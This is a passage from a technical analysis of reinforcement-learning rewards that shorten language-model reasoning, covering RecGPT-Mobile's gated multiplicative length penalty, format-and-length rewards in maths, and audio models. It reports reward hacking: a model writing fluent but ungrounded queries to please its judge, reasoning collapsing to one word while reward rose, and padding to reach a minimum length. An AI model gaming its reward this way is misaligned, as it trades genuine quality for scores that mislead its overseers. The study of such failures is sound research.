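| A0, baseline | 0.628 | 0.620 | 0.706 | 0.640 |
| A1, quality only | 0.762 | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.755 |
| A2, ungated penalty | 0.388 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.475 |
| A3, gate and fixed budget | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| A6, full design | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.921 |

A2 scored higher than A1 on expression but only about half as high on grounding and logic. The model had learned to write fluent queries that had little to do with the shopper.

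How severe the collapse looks depends on how much weight expression has in the judge's score. The weighted scores in the table are consistent with weights of about 40% for grounding, 40% for logic and 20% for expression. If expression had a weight of 70%, with the rest split equally between grounding and logic, A2 would score about the same as the baseline. At 90%, A2 would match A1.

The overall quality figure understates the damage. A2's quality is only 0.7 points below the baseline's, although the judge's weighted score fell from 0.640 to 0.475. The overall figure also counts agreement with the recorded query and support in the shopper's behaviour, and one or both may have improved. A model that repeats recent searches could do well on both. This is a guess, because the report does not break the figure down.

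### What the last reasoning token did

A2's reasoning shrank to a single token before it disappeared completely. RecGPT-Mobile tested whether that token held a compressed form of the reasoning by comparing normal outputs with outputs in which the token was deleted or replaced with a shuffled one.

| Change | Quality | Hard failures | Acceptable queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | −11.08 points | +15.53 points | −9.47 points |
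| Replace it with a shuffled token | +0.23 points | −0.05 points | +0.34 points |

A token with the wrong content worked just as well, so the model needed something in that position, whatever its content. The team concludes that the token marked the boundary between internal processing and the final query. Deletion alone would have suggested that the token carried useful information.

The size of the losses fits this explanation. If failed outputs have a quality of zero and other outputs average about 70%, a 15.53-point rise in the failure rate would lower quality by about 11 points, which is the entire loss. Deleting the token seems to have broken the output rather than made the queries less sensible.

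The team does not report the same test for A6, whose median rationale is 14 tokens, so it is unclear how much A6's queries depend on the rationale's content.

### The gate and the one-sided budget

From A3 onwards, length affects the reward only among acceptable queries. In the full design, this gate uses the set S of responses in a group whose queries qualify. If S has fewer than two members, or if their reasoning lengths hardly differ, length does not affect that group's rewards. Otherwise, the budget B is a low quantile of the reasoning lengths in S, kept between a minimum and a maximum. Like ShorterBetter's target, B comes from the group's good responses.

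A response in S with L reasoning tokens has an excess cost of

C = max(0, L − B) / B

which is zero for any response within the budget. The cost is one-sided because reasoning beyond the budget lowers the reward, while cutting reasoning further below the budget does not raise it. The formula also caps C and avoids dividing by zero.

The reward for an acceptable query is then

R = Q × e^(−λC)

where λ sets the strength of the length penalty. This reward cannot fall below a floor, τ. An unacceptable query earns Q whatever its length, and a hard failure earns −1.

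*AURAL* (2026) uses a similar gate for a speech model that reasons in internal vectors instead of text. It gives a bonus for brevity only when the answer is good enough, and another language model judges the open-ended answers.

A3 ended with slightly higher quality than A1 and a third less reasoning. The team concludes that the gate is the essential safeguard, but A3 differs from A2 in having both a gate and a budget. The budget might have prevented the collapse by itself, since shortening a response that is already within the budget earns no extra reward. The team did not include an ungated version with the same budget, which would settle this.

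### Why multiplying protects quality better than subtracting

Subtracting a length penalty from quality fixes how much quality each token is worth. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, saving 60 tokens makes up for a loss of 0.6 in quality. The table compares this penalty with the multiplicative reward for three invented responses. It uses a qualifying threshold of 0.6 for queries, a budget of 20 tokens and a λ of 0.1, and it leaves out the floor and rank protection.

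| Response | Quality | Reasoning tokens | Q − 0.01 × L | Multiplicative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good query, long reasoning | 0.9 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Good query, short reasoning | 0.8 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Poor query, no reasoning | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Subtracting the length penalty ranks the poor query above the best one. With multiplication, the long response loses 18% of its reward but still scores well above the poor query. The discount is always a fraction of the quality, so a good query keeps a positive reward at any length and a worthless one gains nothing by being short.

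Even with multiplication, the best query would again score below the poor one if λ were above 0.41. Setting the floor τ to the qualifying threshold of 0.6 would prevent this, because every acceptable query would then earn at least as much as any unacceptable one. The report does not give the value of τ, and a lower floor would offer less protection.

Rank protection keeps the length penalty from reversing clear differences in quality among acceptable queries. In the example, the query with a quality of 0.8 ends up with a higher reward than the one with 0.9. If that difference counts as clear, λ must be below 0.059 for this group. If the design cannot preserve the order, it drops the length penalty for the group.

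A6 scores 2.9 points higher than A5 on quality and uses 6 fewer reasoning tokens. It introduces multiplication and rank protection together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

### Nothing in the adaptive weight responds to quality

A5 and A6 adjust the weight λ during training, raising it when the average excess cost is above a target and lowering it when the average is below. λ depends only on length, unlike Su and Cardie's weight, which falls when accuracy drops.

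It also does not detect when reasoning has become short enough. Suppose three acceptable responses have 20, 30 and 40 reasoning tokens and the budget is 20. Their length penalties are 0, 0.5 and 1. If training halves all three lengths, the budget becomes 10 and the penalties stay the same, so the pressure to shorten continues. The minimum budget eventually stops it, as does the gate if too few queries remain acceptable. The report does not give the minimum.

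A6's reasoning shortened from 42 to 14 tokens over the run while its quality rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. Quality was still improving when training ended. A longer run would show whether the reasoning settles at a useful length.

### How far to trust the comparison

The collapse of A2 is too large to be measurement noise, but the smaller differences are less certain. A3, A4 and A5 are within 1.7 points of each other in quality, and the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* includes no repeated runs or margins of error. It also omits the weights in the quality score, the qualifying threshold and most training settings, so outsiders could not reproduce the experiment.

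The same judge helps both to train the models and to grade them, so some of A6's lead may come from learning to write queries that Qwen3-14B scores highly. The team describes human reviews and deliberately misleading test queries as safeguards, but does not publish how often people agreed with the judge. It also does not show that shoppers clicked or bought more with A6's queries. All the results come from one company and one task, in which a few words of evidence are often enough. A budget that works there may be far too tight for mathematics.

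### A length reward that rises and then falls

In mathematics, a length reward can work without a judge or reference answers if it does not favour the shortest response. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on a reward for format and length alone. A program checked that the answer was a valid mathematical expression, but not that it was correct.

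A response in the right format earns 1 point plus a length reward. If x is the response's length as a share of the maximum, the length reward is

- 1 − (1 − x/p)² when x is at most p
- 1 − 2 × ((x − p) / (1 − p))² when x is above p

It rises from 0 at zero length to 1 at the peak, p (usually 0.5), and then falls to −1 at the maximum length. If the maximum is the training limit of 3,072 tokens, a well-formatted response earns a total of about 1 near zero length, 1.75 at 768 tokens, 2 at 1,536 tokens and 1.5 at 2,304 tokens. A response in the wrong format earns at most 0.

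An empty output fails the format check, and a bare answer earns only half the maximum reward. The shape of the reward also affects training when every answer in a group is wrong. If three well-formatted responses have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, all below the length at which the reward peaks, the longest ranks first and training favours longer reasoning. Above that length, training favours shorter reasoning.

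The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests: AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
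| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The format and length reward did about as well as the correctness reward on most of the models, and none of these runs collapsed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses shortened for about 30 steps as the model learned the format, then lengthened again.

The 3.8-point lead over correctness training on that model is probably not meaningful, since more than half of it comes from two extra AIME problems out of 30. Xin and colleagues also tried a reward made of two straight lines with the same peak and endpoints, which averaged only 51.0%. They conclude that the exact shape matters little. If they are right, the gap of almost six points between two similar rewards suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

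Most of the improvement came from format. Before training, the 7B model could often solve the problems but did not do so reliably. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 94% of MATH500, and training with any of the rewards hardly changed that figure. Xin and colleagues therefore say their method depends on the model already having the ability it needs. On OctoThinker-8B, where format alone gave a smaller share of the gain, correctness training was clearly better.

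Accuracy also depends on where the length reward peaks, which p sets. Values of p between 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy. With p at 0.1, the reward peaked at about 307 tokens, and responses shrank throughout training. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. The length reward could not correct this decline because it does not measure whether shorter answers are still right.

As in *To Think or Not to Think*, a reward that keeps rising with length made responses too long, even with a correctness term. When Xin and colleagues trained with correctness plus x, 52.9% of responses reached the length limit by step 54.

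### Reasoning that disappears without a length penalty

A correctness reward can also fail to preserve reasoning when there is no length reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the model whose responses shrank almost to nothing received a reward of 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format. The run does not count as a collapse because the model's accuracy still rose, from 65.2% to 75.2% on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, and from 56.7% to 62.2% on MMAR, which requires more reasoning.

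*Escape the Language Prior* (2026) gives figures for another audio model, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct. GRPO training with rewards for the answer and its format cut the average reasoning from 62.6 words to 1.75 by step 996, while the reward kept rising, to 0.834. By the end, the model might write only "sheep" as its reasoning and "sheep" as its answer. A modified training method kept the reasoning at 53.7 words, and its reward of 0.842 was less than 0.01 higher.

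If reasoning hardly improves the answers, a correctness term barely rewards it, but something else must still make it shorter. The paper suggests that the reasoning shrinks because brief reasoning lowers the risk of formatting errors and because this model already tended to give brief answers.

A format reward does not always keep a model's reasoning long. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning stayed long with the reward. Without it, responses shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 by iteration 60. But Qwen3-Omni-Instruct also had a format reward, and it learned to put a single word between the tags.

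A minimum length is a more direct protection. *Listen, Pause, and Reason* (2026) applies a length reward only to correct answers and penalises those that are too short or too long. However, the model could still pad its answers to reach the minimum.

The study behind the first audio result rewarded the content of the reasoning instead. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote criteria for each question, such as identifying the sound that rules out a wrong answer, and judged which responses met them. Longer responses could meet more criteria, and without a length penalty they grew out of control. The full reward therefore added

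0.5 × (criteria score) + 0.15 × (1 − L/256)

to the reward for answer and format, where L is the number of reasoning tokens. The length term applies to right and wrong answers alike, yet response length stayed stable. Meeting a criterion that makes up a fifth of the criteria score adds 0.1 to the reward, which pays for about 170 tokens. Like the graded quality score, the criteria can also separate the responses in a group whose answers are all wrong.

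With this reward, accuracy reached 78.0% on MMAU and 65.8% on MMAR, about three points higher than with plain GRPO on each. Part of that gain may come from the judge's feedback on what to listen for, rather than from longer reasoning. The gain also depended on the quality of the judge, since accuracy fell below plain GRPO's when a weaker model, GPT-audio-1.5, wrote and judged the criteria.
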